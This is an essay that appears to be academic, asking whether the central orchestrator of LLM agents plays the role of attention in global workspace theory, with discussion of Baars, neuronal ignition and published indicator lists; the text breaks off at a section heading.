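# Central orchestration and competition among specialists for access to a global workspace

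## The workspace, the specialists and the orchestrator

Global workspace theory tries to explain how a mind made of many separate parts can act as one. The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars set it out in a 1988 book, and it has become one of the leading scientific theories of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialists, which are processes that each handle one kind of information or task, such as vision or memory search. They work in parallel and mostly outside awareness. A global workspace, which is a shared store with very limited capacity, connects them. Specialists compete to place content in the workspace, and whatever gets in becomes available to many others at once.

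People who build AI agents also have to get many parts to work together, and most have done it differently. A typical agent has one language model in charge, called the orchestrator, which decides which tool or helper runs next and what information it gets back. The orchestrator may be doing the job that the theory gives to competition, or it may have made that job unnecessary. We need a fairly exact picture of both designs to tell which.

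### Baars's theatre

The workspace idea began in artificial intelligence and later moved into psychology. Interviewed by Ramsøy (2005) in *Global Workspace Theory*, Baars traced it to a speech recognition system that Allen Newell's group built in the 1970s. Many language processors shared a "blackboard", where they posted guesses about the sound and then voted on which was better.

Baars used the global workspace to explain why a system as large as the brain has such a narrow conscious part. People can keep about seven separate items in mind, fewer if they cannot rehearse them, and when they hear two stories at once, one in each ear, they can follow only one. Yet the brain runs an enormous number of specialised networks simultaneously, and these do their detailed work "without specific instructions from some command centre" (Baars, 1997, *In the Theatre of Consciousness*). Baars's answer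 is that the narrow conscious part gives access to all the rest.

Baars compares the global workspace to a theatre. Working memory is the stage, attention is a spotlight, and only what is in the spotlight is conscious. The actors are potential thoughts, images and sensations, which compete for the spotlight. The audience in the dark is made up of unconscious specialists, each of which interprets the performance as best it can.

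The word "set" means one thing after "tennis" and another after "tools". Baars points to evidence that several of the word's other meanings stay active unconsciously for a few tenths of a second before the brain settles on one. These meanings are candidate contents, which specialists have produced and which could enter the workspace but have not yet done so. The selector is whatever determines which candidate gets in, and it may be one component or many interacting ones. On Baars's account, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) summarise it in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, each signal has a level of activation, which specialists can raise by supporting the same signal. A group of specialists that does this is called a coalition.

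Once a content enters the workspace, the workspace broadcasts it to many specialists at once. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global workspace dynamics*, compare this to a fire alarm. Nobody can know in advance exactly who will need to respond, so the alarm goes to everyone and each hearer interprets it locally. They estimate that a broadcast lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds and that a conscious moment holds one to four unrelated items. They also describe the workspace as a function with no fixed location, since competing streams of input can settle on a single winner in many different parts of the cortex and thalamus. In the neuronal version of the theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed, a content takes over the workspace through ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining spread of activity that shuts out rival contents.

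Baars's theatre has a director, which represents the executive functions that guide working memory according to goals. The director works backstage, hears the same broadcast as everyone else, and exerts control through the distributed specialists. Baars and Franklin (2003), in *How conscious experience and working memory interact*, describe executive functions as hierarchies of goals that shape what becomes conscious. Baars also rejects what Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne named the "Cartesian theatre", a mind in which everything comes together at a single point. He agrees that the brain has no such point, and his theory does not need one. Engineers can build such a point into software, however, and an orchestrator looks a lot like one.

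The theory is about consciousness, a word with two senses. A state is access conscious to the extent that it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. It is phenomenally conscious if being in it feels like something, as being in pain does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read the theory as covering both senses, but they are mainly interested in experience. The question about orchestrators concerns an agent's architecture, meaning which parts it has, what passes between them and what controls entry to the shared store. One can answer that question without knowing whether the agent feels anything.

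### Two kinds of attention

Selection in the theory has two sources, and an everyday case of each helps to keep them apart.

Top-down attention is selection driven by the current goals or the current contents of the workspace. In a well-known experiment, people watch a video of a basketball game and count the passes that one team makes. A person in a gorilla suit walks among the players, and many viewers never notice. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) attributes this to the counting task, which gives priority to information about that team's passes, so the gorilla can lose the competition and stay outside the workspace.

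Bottom-up attention selects a candidate for its own strength, whether or not anyone was looking for it. Someone following one voice and ignoring another may still notice their own name in the ignored voice. Baars (1997), in *Metaphors of Consciousness and Attention in the Brain*, attributes this to automatic interrupts from areas such as the brain stem, pain systems and emotional centres, which he treats as separate from voluntary control by the frontal cortex.

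A signal can be strong in this sense because it matters to the listener, which is how a name spoken no louder than the words around it gets through. For this to happen, some specialist must have processed the ignored voice, unprompted, far enough to recognise the name. Bottom-up attention therefore depends on specialists that work without being called on.

### How a language agent works

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The text it can take in at one time is its context. On its own a model cannot open a file or look up today's weather. A language agent is a program that surrounds a model with tools and feeds the results back to it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle for the company's Claude models, and it runs roughly like this:

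1. The program sends the model its context: the user's request, any instructions, and a list of the available tools with the inputs each one accepts.
2. The model reads the context and writes either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs.
3. A program outside the model runs the tool.
4. The program appends the result to the conversation.
5. The model reads the longer context and goes round again, until it replies without calling a tool.

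Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent handling a request to fix some failing tests. The model calls the test runner, which reports three failures. It next calls the file reader to open two files. Then it edits one of them and calls the test runner again, and the tests pass. On the fourth turn it writes a short report and the loop ends. The test runner and the file reader run only when the model calls them.

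Instructions, tool calls and tool outputs stay in the context from turn to turn, so it grows until it nears its limit, when the program replaces the older part with a summary. By the standards of global workspace theory, this is an unusual shared store. Baars and colleagues describe a conscious moment as holding a handful of items for a fraction of a second, whereas a context can hold several whole files for an hour. Also, only the model reads the whole context, while a tool that reads files receives just a file name.

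A tool can also be another agent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes a subagent as a separate instance of Claude with its own context, which does a task and returns only the result. According to Anthropic, the parent normally passes it nothing from the conversation except a written prompt, so the prompt has to contain any file paths or earlier decisions the subagent needs. Even if a subagent reads thirty files and follows several false leads, only its final message is added to the parent's context. Two such subagents share no context, so what one discovers reaches the other only if the parent passes it on or the first leaves it in a file that the other opens.

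The orchestrator is the model or program that decides which tool or subagent runs and what returns to the context. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) defines it as an agent's central decision-making unit, responsible for reasoning, planning and memory. In *AION* (2026), a system for analysing time series, the orchestrator chooses the next specialised role and the evidence that later steps must carry forward.

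Choosing which specialist works and choosing what information stays in view are separate decisions. Workspace theory is mostly about the second. In the simple loop, though, the first largely determines the second, because whatever the tool returns goes straight into the context.

### Three arrangements

Designs differ in what activates a specialist and in what determines whether its content enters the workspace. Suppose a coding agent is repairing failing tests in a project that also contains an exposed password, which a security scanner would detect.

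With calling on demand, a specialist runs only when the orchestrator calls it. In the loop described in Anthropic's documentation, for example, tests run when Claude asks for them. The orchestrator finds the password only if it calls the scanner or happens to read the file containing the password for another reason. Otherwise, there is no candidate content about the password to select or reject.

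When an orchestrator chooses among proposals, specialists offer contents without being asked, and the orchestrator reads them and picks. For example, the scanner would report the password while the test runner reported its failures, and the orchestrator would consider both. Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, describes a system of roughly this kind. On every cycle, one agent drafts several candidate thoughts, another scores each from −5 to +5, and a "Meta Agent" selects one. The scores are advisory, so the Meta Agent may select a thought that didn't score highest. The system differs from Baars's theatre in that all the candidates come from a single agent rather than from many competing sources.

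Under competition by strength, each candidate has a score or activation level, and a fixed rule or mutual inhibition determines the winner. The password would enter if its score beat the others, regardless of what the orchestrator was working on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini sketch a language agent that works this way. A function periodically selects 50 items that may enter the workspace. Ten are the most salient perceptions, and the other 40 are the beliefs, desires and plans that rank highest on a weighted mix of importance, recency and relevance to the current situation. In their scheme, importance and salience serve as bottom-up attention, and relevance serves as top-down attention.

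A competition can also take place inside a neural network, with no list of ranked sentences. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a small network with four modules, each of which puts forward a packet of information. The packets compete with one another and with an empty option through a softmax, a standard function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. If candidate *i* has score *s<sub>i</sub>*, its weight is

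*w<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*)

where the sum runs over all five options. What goes out to the modules is a blend of the packets in proportion to these weights. No packet wins outright, then, unless its score is well above the rest.

Choosing among proposals differs from competition by strength in how the final selection is made. In Shang's system, a component reads the candidates and can overrule any ranking of them. The distinction can look blurred when a language model supplies the scores for a competition, as in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's sketch, where the model judges how important each belief is. But the selection is then made by arithmetic on those scores.

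### What the orchestrator might be

Baars's theory requires an architecture to admit selected content to a limited workspace and broadcast it, but leaves open how to do this, including how to build the selector. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) makes this point when it calls the theory a function rather than a recipe. The theory is therefore compatible with at least four answers about orchestrators.

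One view is that the orchestrator is the attention mechanism. On this view, any selector that does what attention does counts as attention, and a language model does this when it selects what enters the context based on its goals and what it has just read. Global workspace theory already includes a director who steers the spotlight.

The opposite view is that the orchestrator replaces the workspace with supervision. In a supervisory system, a controller assigns work to specialists and receives their reports, but the specialists do not influence one another through a shared workspace. The argument for this view is that a specialist that is not called has no means of competing, and that a subagent never receives a broadcast of what other subagents found.

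Any workspace may instead lie inside the controlling model. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that a privileged set of a language model's internal representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing is not. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in their commentary on that work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the reportable part in a band of the model's intermediate layers, the middle stages of its text processing. If the workspace is there, tools are to the agent roughly what eyes and hands are to a brain, and the way the orchestrator calls them may have little to do with global workspace theory.

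Or competition may not be essential. Perhaps a workspace needs only a shared store and a broadcast, and brains use competition only because the store has so little room. Published lists of what a workspace requires disagree, including on whether the store has to be small. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it does not, because a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would still be conscious. But they keep competition among their own conditions.

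Some of these answers are compatible. An agent could be a supervisory system in relation to its tools and subagents and still have a workspace inside the model that runs it. The right answer could also depend on the arrangement, since an orchestrator that reads unsolicited proposals has candidates to select from, while one that only calls tools on demand may not.

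## What workspace theory says does the selecting

Global workspace theory allows engineers to build the selector in many ways, but its developers did describe how selection might work in a brain. Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, described it in terms of votes and goals. Dehaene, Changeux and their colleagues later described it in terms of neurons that excite and inhibit one another. Other researchers have since reduced the theory to lists of conditions for machines, and the lists differ on how closely a machine's selector must follow either description.

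### Votes from specialists

Baars's book describes a "popularity voting contest" in which specialists can raise or lower a message's activation. If the activation drops below a certain level, or a rival message gains more, the message fades from the workspace and the rival takes its place.

Baars's example is the sentence "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". "I scream" and "ice cream" can sound identical, so a specialist that handles only sounds cannot tell them apart. A grammar specialist predicts a subject and a verb at the start of the sentence and a noun after "for", so it supports "I scream" in the first place and "ice cream" in the second. For Baars, the advantage of a workspace is that specialists can contribute even when nobody could have known beforehand that they would be relevant. The security scanner is such a specialist when a user asks a coding agent only about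 failing tests.

Voting creates a difficulty that Baars named the Threshold Paradox. A message needs support to enter the workspace, but the specialists that might support it receive it only after it has been broadcast. Baars proposed two solutions and didn't choose between them. A message may gather support in a series of smaller workspaces, like waiting rooms, on its way to the global one. Or every message may get global access for a moment too short for anyone to report, and stay only if it recruits enough support in that time.

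An orchestrator that reads every proposal avoids the paradox, because a candidate needs no supporters to be read. The drawback is that one component has to read everything.

To stay in the workspace, a message needs positive feedback from the specialists that receive it as well as high activation, according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reading of the 1988 book. Baars introduced the feedback requirement to explain why people stop noticing things that repeat. Once a message contains nothing new for the specialists receiving it, they stop supporting it and it fades. The receivers therefore help select what stays in the workspace. Tools have no such role in the usual agent loop, where a file stays in the context whether or not any tool has a use for it.

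### Goals, interruptions and menus

Votes of this kind do not reflect the whole system's goals. Baars thought this was harmless when there is plenty of time but dangerous when there is not, as when a stray thought comes to someone walking along the edge of a cliff. He also thought that existing goals should not control everything that enters the workspace, because some information turns out to matter only later. He therefore described two kinds of attention, automatic and voluntary, in which goals play different roles.

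Automatic attention is at work when a person listening to a football game on the radio notices their own name. Some specialist identifies the name unconsciously. The name then activates a high-level goal that conflicts with the lower-level goals keeping the game in the workspace, and the disruption lets the name in. On this account, the name is a strong candidate because of the listener's lasting goals, even though it is unrelated to the current one. The line between bottom-up and top-down attention is therefore not perfectly sharp.

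Baars used the same example to argue that the brain identifies all its input but saves resources by not broadcasting most of it. This addressed a problem with older theories, in which attention was a filter that spared the brain the work of processing unimportant input. Such a filter would save no work, because it would have to work out what something means before judging it unimportant.

When tool calls take time and money, an orchestrator that calls tools only on demand saves both, because uncalled tools do no work. But calling tools only on demand also removes the unprompted processing that lets people notice their own name in a conversation they were ignoring.

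Baars describes voluntary attention as "conscious control of access to consciousness". When someone decides to watch the news, an image of that goal enters the workspace. The workspace broadcasts it to all the specialists, and those that can help respond, including the ones that move the eyes. He suggests that the specialists for attention may be among the others. So a person can deliberately direct their attention without anything sending an order to a particular specialist, whereas a tool call names a specific tool.

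Baars adds an Options Context for choices between alternatives. It works like a computer's file directory, which lets someone see what is available before opening anything. A question such as "What should I do next?" brings up the options, and a decision process picks one. Both specialists and goals may vote on the options. If two deep goals support different options, the person has a dilemma.

The book thus describes two of the arrangements found in AI agents. The voting contest is competition by strength. The Options Context is close to choosing among proposals, except that no single component has to make the choice. The Options Context may also be the better comparison for an agent, because an orchestrator deciding what to do next works at the slower of the two speeds Baars describes. He says competition between momentary perceptions takes about a tenth of a second, but a person weighing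 a hard question may take seconds, minutes or hours.

Baars later described attention as a spotlight, and in the 1997 article he says that unconscious systems "behind the scenes" shape what appears in the bright spot. One of his examples is a map in the right parietal lobe that gives visual scenes their spatial setting. Another is the set of philosophical assumptions that people bring, without noticing, to the subject of consciousness. These examples are so different that they could hardly belong to one controller, although the spotlight image can suggest that someone is directing it.

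### Ignition

In the neuronal version of the theory, a content's strength, rather than a vote, determines whether it is selected. Dehaene, Changeux and their colleagues start from the idea that a content can be strong because the stimulus is strong or because attention amplifies a weaker stimulus that is relevant to the task. A content that becomes strong enough triggers ignition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote a definition from a 2020 review by Mashour and colleagues, in which ignition leaves the workspace neurons that code for one content active and inhibits the rest.

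Each candidate suppresses the others until one is left, and no part of this system reads the candidates and compares them. The result is all or nothing, unlike the blend that a softmax produces.

Top-down influence still needs a source. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, a 1998 paper by Dehaene and colleagues names five main kinds of specialist connected to the workspace: perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and movement. Presumably, then, the attentional systems also receive the broadcast, and what is in the workspace now can affect what they amplify next.

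Baars and colleagues take a similar view in their 2013 paper, comparing coalitions to radio channels that compete for a narrow band of frequencies. Two global broadcasts would interfere with each other, so only one can happen at a time. They suggest that this interference may explain why consciousness holds so little. Where a broadcast starts depends on its content. The sight of a coffee cup may start one from the visual cortex, and the feeling of having a word on the tip of one's tongue may start one from the frontal lobes. That counts against treating the frontal lobes, the usual home of executive control, as the only gate. These are the theory's claims, and experiments with masked and rival images have to test them.

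### Whether a central selector is compatible with the theory

Both accounts describe selection as spread over many parts. It does not follow that the theory requires it to be.

Baars's remark that specialists work without a command centre comes closest to ruling out a central selector, but it is about how they carry out their tasks and leaves open how one of their results gets into the workspace. His Options Context includes a "decision process", whose workings he mostly leaves open. Dehaene and colleagues give a functional reason for selection in a 2021 passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. An animal or an autonomous AI system has to act, so it must settle on one of many possible courses of action. A central selector can do this as well as competing specialists can.

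Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that a system could do without ignition. On their reading of the theory, consciousness is useful because it sorts important information from unimportant, keeps the system's picture of the world coherent, coordinates the specialists and catches errors. They see no reason why these functions should depend on a particular nonlinear burst of neural activity. Their argument is persuasive if the functions are what matter. They acknowledge that it will not persuade someone who thinks consciousness depends on how a brain carries out those functions.

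So the theory seems to require competition and to permit a central selector. In both accounts, competition means that the candidates exist before anything selects among them and that their own strength helps decide the result. Baars adds that the receivers can let a winning content drop. A single component could in principle meet all these constraints if it read what the specialists offer, took account of their support and dropped any content that none of them could use. A component that decides alone which specialist will produce anything is much further from either account.

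### What the lists of conditions require

The best-known list comes from a 2023 report by Butlin, Long and colleagues. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they drew 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories and concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these indicators. A 2025 follow-up described the method more formally and argued that it could include a wider range of theories. Four of the 2023 indicators come from workspace theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reproduce these four, along with a 2021 list by VanRullen and Kanai and a 2022 list by Juliani and colleagues, before giving their own list.

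In *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026) propose six markers for judging AI systems built on language models. They say the markers concern architecture and would not prove that a system is conscious.

On selection, the five lists compare as follows.

| List | How content gets in | Whether losers must stay out | Whether the system's current state must affect selection |
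|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and colleagues | An attention mechanism selects information from the specialists | Yes, because the workspace has limited capacity | Yes |
| VanRullen and Kanai | Attention prioritises competing inputs | Not stated | No, though they discuss top-down attention |
| Juliani and colleagues | The workspace can attend selectively to the specialists | Not stated | Not stated |
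| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Representations compete to pass through a bottleneck | Yes, at the bottleneck | Yes, together with the activity of the specialists |
| Tait and colleagues | A coordinator or rule commits one candidate or a limited set | Yes, for that cycle | Yes, through the current goal |

None of the lists rules out a central selector. The list from Juliani and colleagues makes selective attention an ability of the central workspace itself, and according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, this attention applies both to what comes in from the specialists and to what goes back out to them. An orchestrator that decides which subagent to consult and what to tell it does something very similar.

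Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set a stricter condition in which both the specialists' activity and the state of the workspace must influence which specialists gain access. They derive this from the uses of consciousness. The specialists' signals must affect selection if the system is to sort important information from unimportant, and the workspace must influence what comes next if the system is to coordinate specialists or correct errors. They are less sure that the workspace's influence is necessary. They have only weak intuitions about whether a conscious being that lost its top-down attention would stop being conscious, and allow that others may reasonably leave this requirement out.

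None of these lists includes the positive feedback that Baars required from receiving specialists. In a preface he added in 2011, Baars complained that many discussions deal with only one-fifth of his theory, because they treat global broadcast as its only claim when he had proposed five necessary conditions. He has a point about selection, because a system can meet every one of these lists even if its specialists cannot reject what they receive.

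### What counts as selecting

Tait and colleagues describe in the most detail what a selector must do. It can be any "process, mechanism, or rule-set", so a single coordinator qualifies. Each time the workspace updates, several producers must supply candidates, and the selector must choose one or a limited number of them. The winners become available throughout the system, and the losers must not gain comparable influence during that cycle.

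They also exclude several things that can pass for selection. One is "last write wins", a rule by which the latest arrival replaces whatever was there. Another is fixed arbitration that ignores the evidence, such as a program that always puts the test runner's output ahead of the scanner's, however serious the scanner's finding. A model that writes a paragraph explaining its choice and then acts as if it had made a different one does not qualify either.

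The simple agent loop does badly by this standard. The program appends whatever the tool has just returned, so content gets in because it is recent. Older content stays too, so this isn't quite "last write wins", but it also means that nothing has lost a competition. Some content does drop out when the context fills up and the program shortens it. Tait and colleagues would not count that as competition either, since they exclude truncation and other resource limits unrelated to a policy for admitting content.

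A related worry is that a system's apparent judgement may come from its user. If a user chooses the documents that a model can search and writes instructions about what is important, the model may appear to pick out what matters when the user has already done so. This has been called a "homunculus in the loop", after the imagined little person inside the head who does the real thinking. The same worry applies to an orchestrator if its instructions specify which tool to call in each case.

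The standard Tait and colleagues use fits the theory poorly in one respect. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has many attention heads that influence a shared internal state in parallel. Tait and colleagues treat this as weaker evidence of selection than a distinct coordinator would be, because it is distributed and soft and does not explicitly suppress the losers. The objection about suppression is fair, but Baars's voting contest and ignition are also distributed, so being distributed should not count against a selector. A reader who took the markers as the theory's own view might conclude that an orchestrator fits the theory better, which is close to the reverse of how its founders described the brain.

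### Querying one specialist after another

The last of Butlin and colleagues' four conditions looks at first like a description of an orchestrator. It calls for "state-dependent attention", which lets a system use the workspace to query specialists in succession and so perform complex tasks. A coding agent seems to do this. It runs the tests, reads the failures, opens the file they point to, edits it and runs the tests again. Each call depends on what the last one put into the context.

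An orchestrator would easily meet a condition that concerned only this capacity, but this condition describes the capacity as a result of attention. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the report as saying that the attention mechanism "selects information from the modules for representation in the workspace", and they also take the report to require bottom-up attention. A tool call instead selects a specialist, which then produces information that has not been compared with anything.

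An agent's state can determine what enters the workspace with or without competition between specialists. Suppose the test runner and the security scanner have both finished, and the agent's current goal tips the balance towards the test failures. This is state-dependent attention in the list's sense. It also involves competition, because the scanner had produced a report, and a more serious one might have won. If the agent's goal instead leads it to call the test runner and never the scanner, the state still determines what enters, but there is no competition because the scanner has produced no report.

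A query placed in a workspace is also available to every specialist, as another of the report's conditions requires of everything in the workspace. A specialist that nobody thought to query may therefore supply the answer. An orchestrator's query reaches only the tool or subagent it names. This difference is slight with a handful of well-understood tools, since the orchestrator will usually know which one to query, but it grows with the number of specialists and with how little the orchestrator knows about each.

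An orchestrator, then, has the ability that the condition describes without the mechanism that Butlin and colleagues expect to produce it. Whether that should count depends on whether one cares about the ability or the mechanism. Butlin and colleagues offer their conditions as indicators, and an indicator is less reliable when a system can meet it through another mechanism.

### Control without a controller

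Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with how inputs steer a system, might seem a natural place to look for a case that a workspace needs a controller. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, does apply it to the workspace, but uses "control" in a different sense. Kanai, who also co-wrote the 2021 list, takes a small group of nodes in a larger network and asks whether it does the work of a workspace. In the simplest version, two equations describe the group:

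*z*<sub>t+1</sub> = *A z*<sub>t</sub> + *B u*<sub>t</sub>

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *C z*<sub>t</sub>

Here *z* is the state of the group, *u* is the activity reaching it from the rest of the network, and *y* is the effect it sends back. The matrix *A* describes how the group's state develops on its own, *B* how outside activity changes it, and *C* how that state affects the rest of the network.

Two properties then matter. Reachability concerns which states of the group the rest of the network can bring about. Observability concerns which differences in its state make a difference to the rest. A workspace needs both, and it needs them to match, so that what specialists put in is also what gets out. Kanai expresses this as

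*Q* = capacity × alignment

where *Q* is the total amount that the group actually passes on. Capacity is the most that it could pass on, given how strongly it receives and sends. Alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of that capacity it achieves.

Kanai showed why alignment matters by simulating a network of 64 nodes that contained a real four-node workspace and several decoys. One decoy combined two nodes that mostly received with two that mostly sent. A naive measure, which scored groups on their access to the rest of the network without checking whether signals could pass through them, rated this decoy above the real workspace (4.107 to 3.074). But the decoy's alignment was only 0.145, compared with 0.978 for the workspace, because it took in one set of signals and sent out another.

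Similarly, an orchestrator in a team of agents might read long reports from its subagents and write long prompts to them, yet pass on very little of what the reports contained. It would look like a workspace to someone who only counted the messages in and out.

The model has no orchestrator, however. Kanai says that it does not explain how contents compete, why they enter the workspace one at a time or how one suppresses another. In one simulation, a route through the workspace opens when a context variable changes, but the model has no policy of its own for directing attention. According to Kanai, a fuller version would need separate inputs for different contents, an internal selection process, and a value signal that strengthens some routes over others. Either a central controller or mutual inhibition could supply these, so the mathematics is compatible with both.

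### Five questions about any selector

These accounts and lists suggest five questions that apply equally to a language model, a scoring rule and a network of neurons. The example is again the coding agent fixing tests in a project with an exposed password.

1. Do specialists produce candidates without being called? If the security scanner runs only on request, the password may never become a candidate. The specialists also have to be separate. Tait and colleagues do not count repeated calls to one model under different prompts unless the calls have distinct roles, for example because each has its own state. They do not insist that specialists run at the same moment, only that one need not wait for another's result.

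2. Does a candidate's strength affect the outcome? One can test this by keeping the agent's goal the same and varying the candidate. A scanner that reports a live password to a customer database should have a better chance of getting in than one that reports an untidy file name. If both always wait until the tests pass, strength is doing nothing.

3. Does the selector choose among contents, or only among processes? Deciding to run the scanner is a choice of process, and admitting its finding is a choice of content. The distinction applies inside models too. Some are divided into "experts", with a gate that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Tait and colleagues describe this gate as selecting computation, which they distinguish from a coordinator that suppresses the contents it has not selected.

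4. Do the losers stay out while the winner reaches many specialists? Both parts matter. A context that admits every result has no losers, and a result that only the orchestrator reads has not been broadcast. It is also worth checking that the specialists receive the content that won. A one-line prompt based on it may have lost whatever made it important.

5. Does the state of the workspace bias the next selection? Here one keeps the candidates the same and changes the goal. If the user now asks for a security review, the password should beat the test failures. An agent that calls tools on demand will probably respond to the new goal by calling the scanner, so it can do well on this question even if it fails the other four.

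## Arguments for and against treating an orchestrator as attention

Global workspace theory allows a single component to decide what enters the workspace. There are two arguments for thinking that the orchestrators in actual agents do this, and three against. The objections apply to different kinds of orchestrator.

### The argument from function

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mind, or part of a mind, is what it does. Dennett (2000), in *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, sums it up with the proverb "handsome is as handsome does", and points out that wings can power flight without feathers. Applied to attention, the argument runs:

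1. A process counts as attention, in the sense that matters to workspace theory, if it does what attention does in the theory.
2. What attention does is let a few contents into the workspace for good reasons, such as their importance or their bearing on a goal.
3. An orchestrator can do that.
4. So an orchestrator can be attention, however many or few parts take part in the decision.

The number of parts that select the contents does not seem to matter. If four voting specialists and one central component would admit the same contents in every circumstance, the rest of the system would receive the same broadcasts either way.

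The weak point is the phrase "good reasons", which could mean reasons the selector has detected or reasons that exist whether or not it has detected them. Someone absorbed in a book has a good reason to attend to smoke before they notice it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Baars's remark that "absorption does not protect us from high-priority signals", and they credit unconscious attention with letting such signals through. If this is part of attention's function, a process that admits only what it is already searching for performs that function only partially.

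Dennett describes how some functionalists in cognitive science mistakenly hoped to ignore the brain's chemistry, then learned that its chemical messengers affect what neurons compute. He argues that this did not defeat functionalism, because the chemistry mattered for functional reasons. Similarly, a defender of orchestrators may leave out a feature of the brain's selection process only after checking that it does nothing important. The argument from function shows that a single selector could be attention, but leaves open whether any particular orchestrator is.

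### Control as a form of attention

Another argument for treating an orchestrator as attention is that it selects according to current goals. In the theory, such selection is a form of attention, called top-down attention.

Baars's work offers plenty of support for treating an orchestrator as attention, beginning with the backstage director in his theater metaphor for consciousness. Baars, Ramsoy and Laureys (2003), in *Brain, conscious experience and the observing self*, also suggest that some prefrontal regions help select what enters consciousness. In 1997 Baars gave the example of anti-smoking campaigns. Habitual smokers light cigarettes largely automatically. By persuading them that smoking threatens their lives, a campaign connects the act to a high-level goal, which makes them conscious of it more often.

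The premises are true, but doing one of the things attention does is not the same as doing all of them. In the 2003 article's version of the theatre, the audience claps or boos, and an actor who gets booed may change his words or give way to the next performer. The director influences a contest that would go on without him. Baars also wrote in 1997 that "the theatre is not an executive", and compared the brain's executive systems to governments that try to control the news media. Unlike an orchestrator that starts every tool itself, such a government has to deal with stories it did not ask for.

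Dennett doubts that the brain literally has top-down control, because no part of it sits at the top. He would keep the term as a loose label for the net effect of many sideways influences, some competitive and some cooperative. This is no objection to building an orchestrator, since a designer can put a controller at the top of an agent. But if Dennett is right, top-down attention in the brain is partly a product of competition, which makes it a poor precedent for a controller that works without competition.

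### Nothing to select from

The simplest objection generalises the case of the uncalled security scanner:

1. Contents compete only if they exist before the selector chooses one of them.
2. A specialist that runs only on demand has no content until the orchestrator calls it.
3. So the contents of uncalled specialists do not compete.
4. If the orchestrator calls specialists one at a time and admits whatever comes back, no specialist's content ever competes with another's.

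A story of Dennett's illustrates what it means to lose a competition, though he uses it to make a different point. A novelist named Jim has books in the shops and a magazine cover ready to print when an earthquake destroys San Francisco and takes over the news. Jim loses to the earthquake, but he was a real contender and may become famous the following month. A specialist that the orchestrator never calls is more like a novelist who has not written the book, because it has produced nothing that could compete.

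One possible reply is that brains also miss whatever they fail to sample. People cannot see what is behind them, and turning one's head is a little like calling a tool. It is true that no system generates every possible candidate. But a person's other specialists keep producing candidates whichever way the person looks, so someone facing forward can still hear a crash behind them, feel a pain or remember an appointment. In the simple agent loop, by contrast, the other tools do nothing while the test runner works.

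A defender could also point out that the orchestrator weighs several options before each call, such as running the tests again, opening a configuration file or asking the user a question. These options do compete, but the orchestrator produces all of them from its context and training. It can only guess at a disk fault that no tool has reported.

Some agents can call several tools at once and receive several results together, but if the program adds all the results to the context, none is excluded. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar criticism of the agents in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Everything that one of these agents perceives, believes or plans goes into a single memory file. A retrieval function later selects some entries for the language model to read, which is a kind of bottleneck, but there is no bottleneck on the way into the file.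 Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give this as one reason for concluding that global workspace theory provides no plausible case for calling these agents conscious.

The objection therefore succeeds against an orchestrator that calls specialists on demand, but not against one that reads unsolicited proposals. Tait and colleagues are more lenient. They rate the evidence for coordinated selection as "partial" in GPT, Claude and Gemini with tools, because tool calling gives the system an explicit point of coordination. But their own definition requires several producers to supply candidates in each cycle, and a tool interface does not ensure that. The rating seems generous for an agent that only calls tools on demand.

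### Choosing a process and choosing a content

Another objection is that attention selects contents, whereas an orchestrator only selects processes, and does so before it knows what they will return.

Sometimes an orchestrator can predict what a process will return. An agent that reopens a file it wrote two minutes ago can predict most of what it will read, so choosing the process comes close to choosing the content. But the more predictable a result is, the less the agent learns from it. In information theory, a result expected with probability *p* carries −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. If the agent was 99% sure that its tests would pass, a pass gives it about 0.014 bits. If it thought passing and failing equally likely, a pass gives it one bit. Baars holds that conscious contents must be informative, meaning that they require the nervous system to adapt. An orchestrator therefore comes closest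 to choosing the contents of a workspace when those contents are least informative.

A better defence is that in some published designs attention selects a specialist, much as an orchestrator picks a tool. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reproduce one such condition from VanRullen and Kanai's 2021 list. When attention connects a module to the workspace, the system copies the module's activity into the workspace and immediately broadcasts it to the other modules.

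Unlike an idle specialist, the module already has some activity to copy. The same list describes inputs that compete for the workspace, so a module's activity can help determine whether attention selects it. Selecting a specialist that already has something to offer is a way of selecting content, whereas selecting an idle one only starts work that may produce content. The objection about processes therefore reduces to the earlier one about missing candidates.

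An orchestrator chooses among contents at certain points. For example, it selects which parts of a long search result to include in a subagent's instructions, and a model that summarises an old conversation selects what to keep. But these choices determine what leaves the context or stays in it after the material has already entered.

### The homunculus

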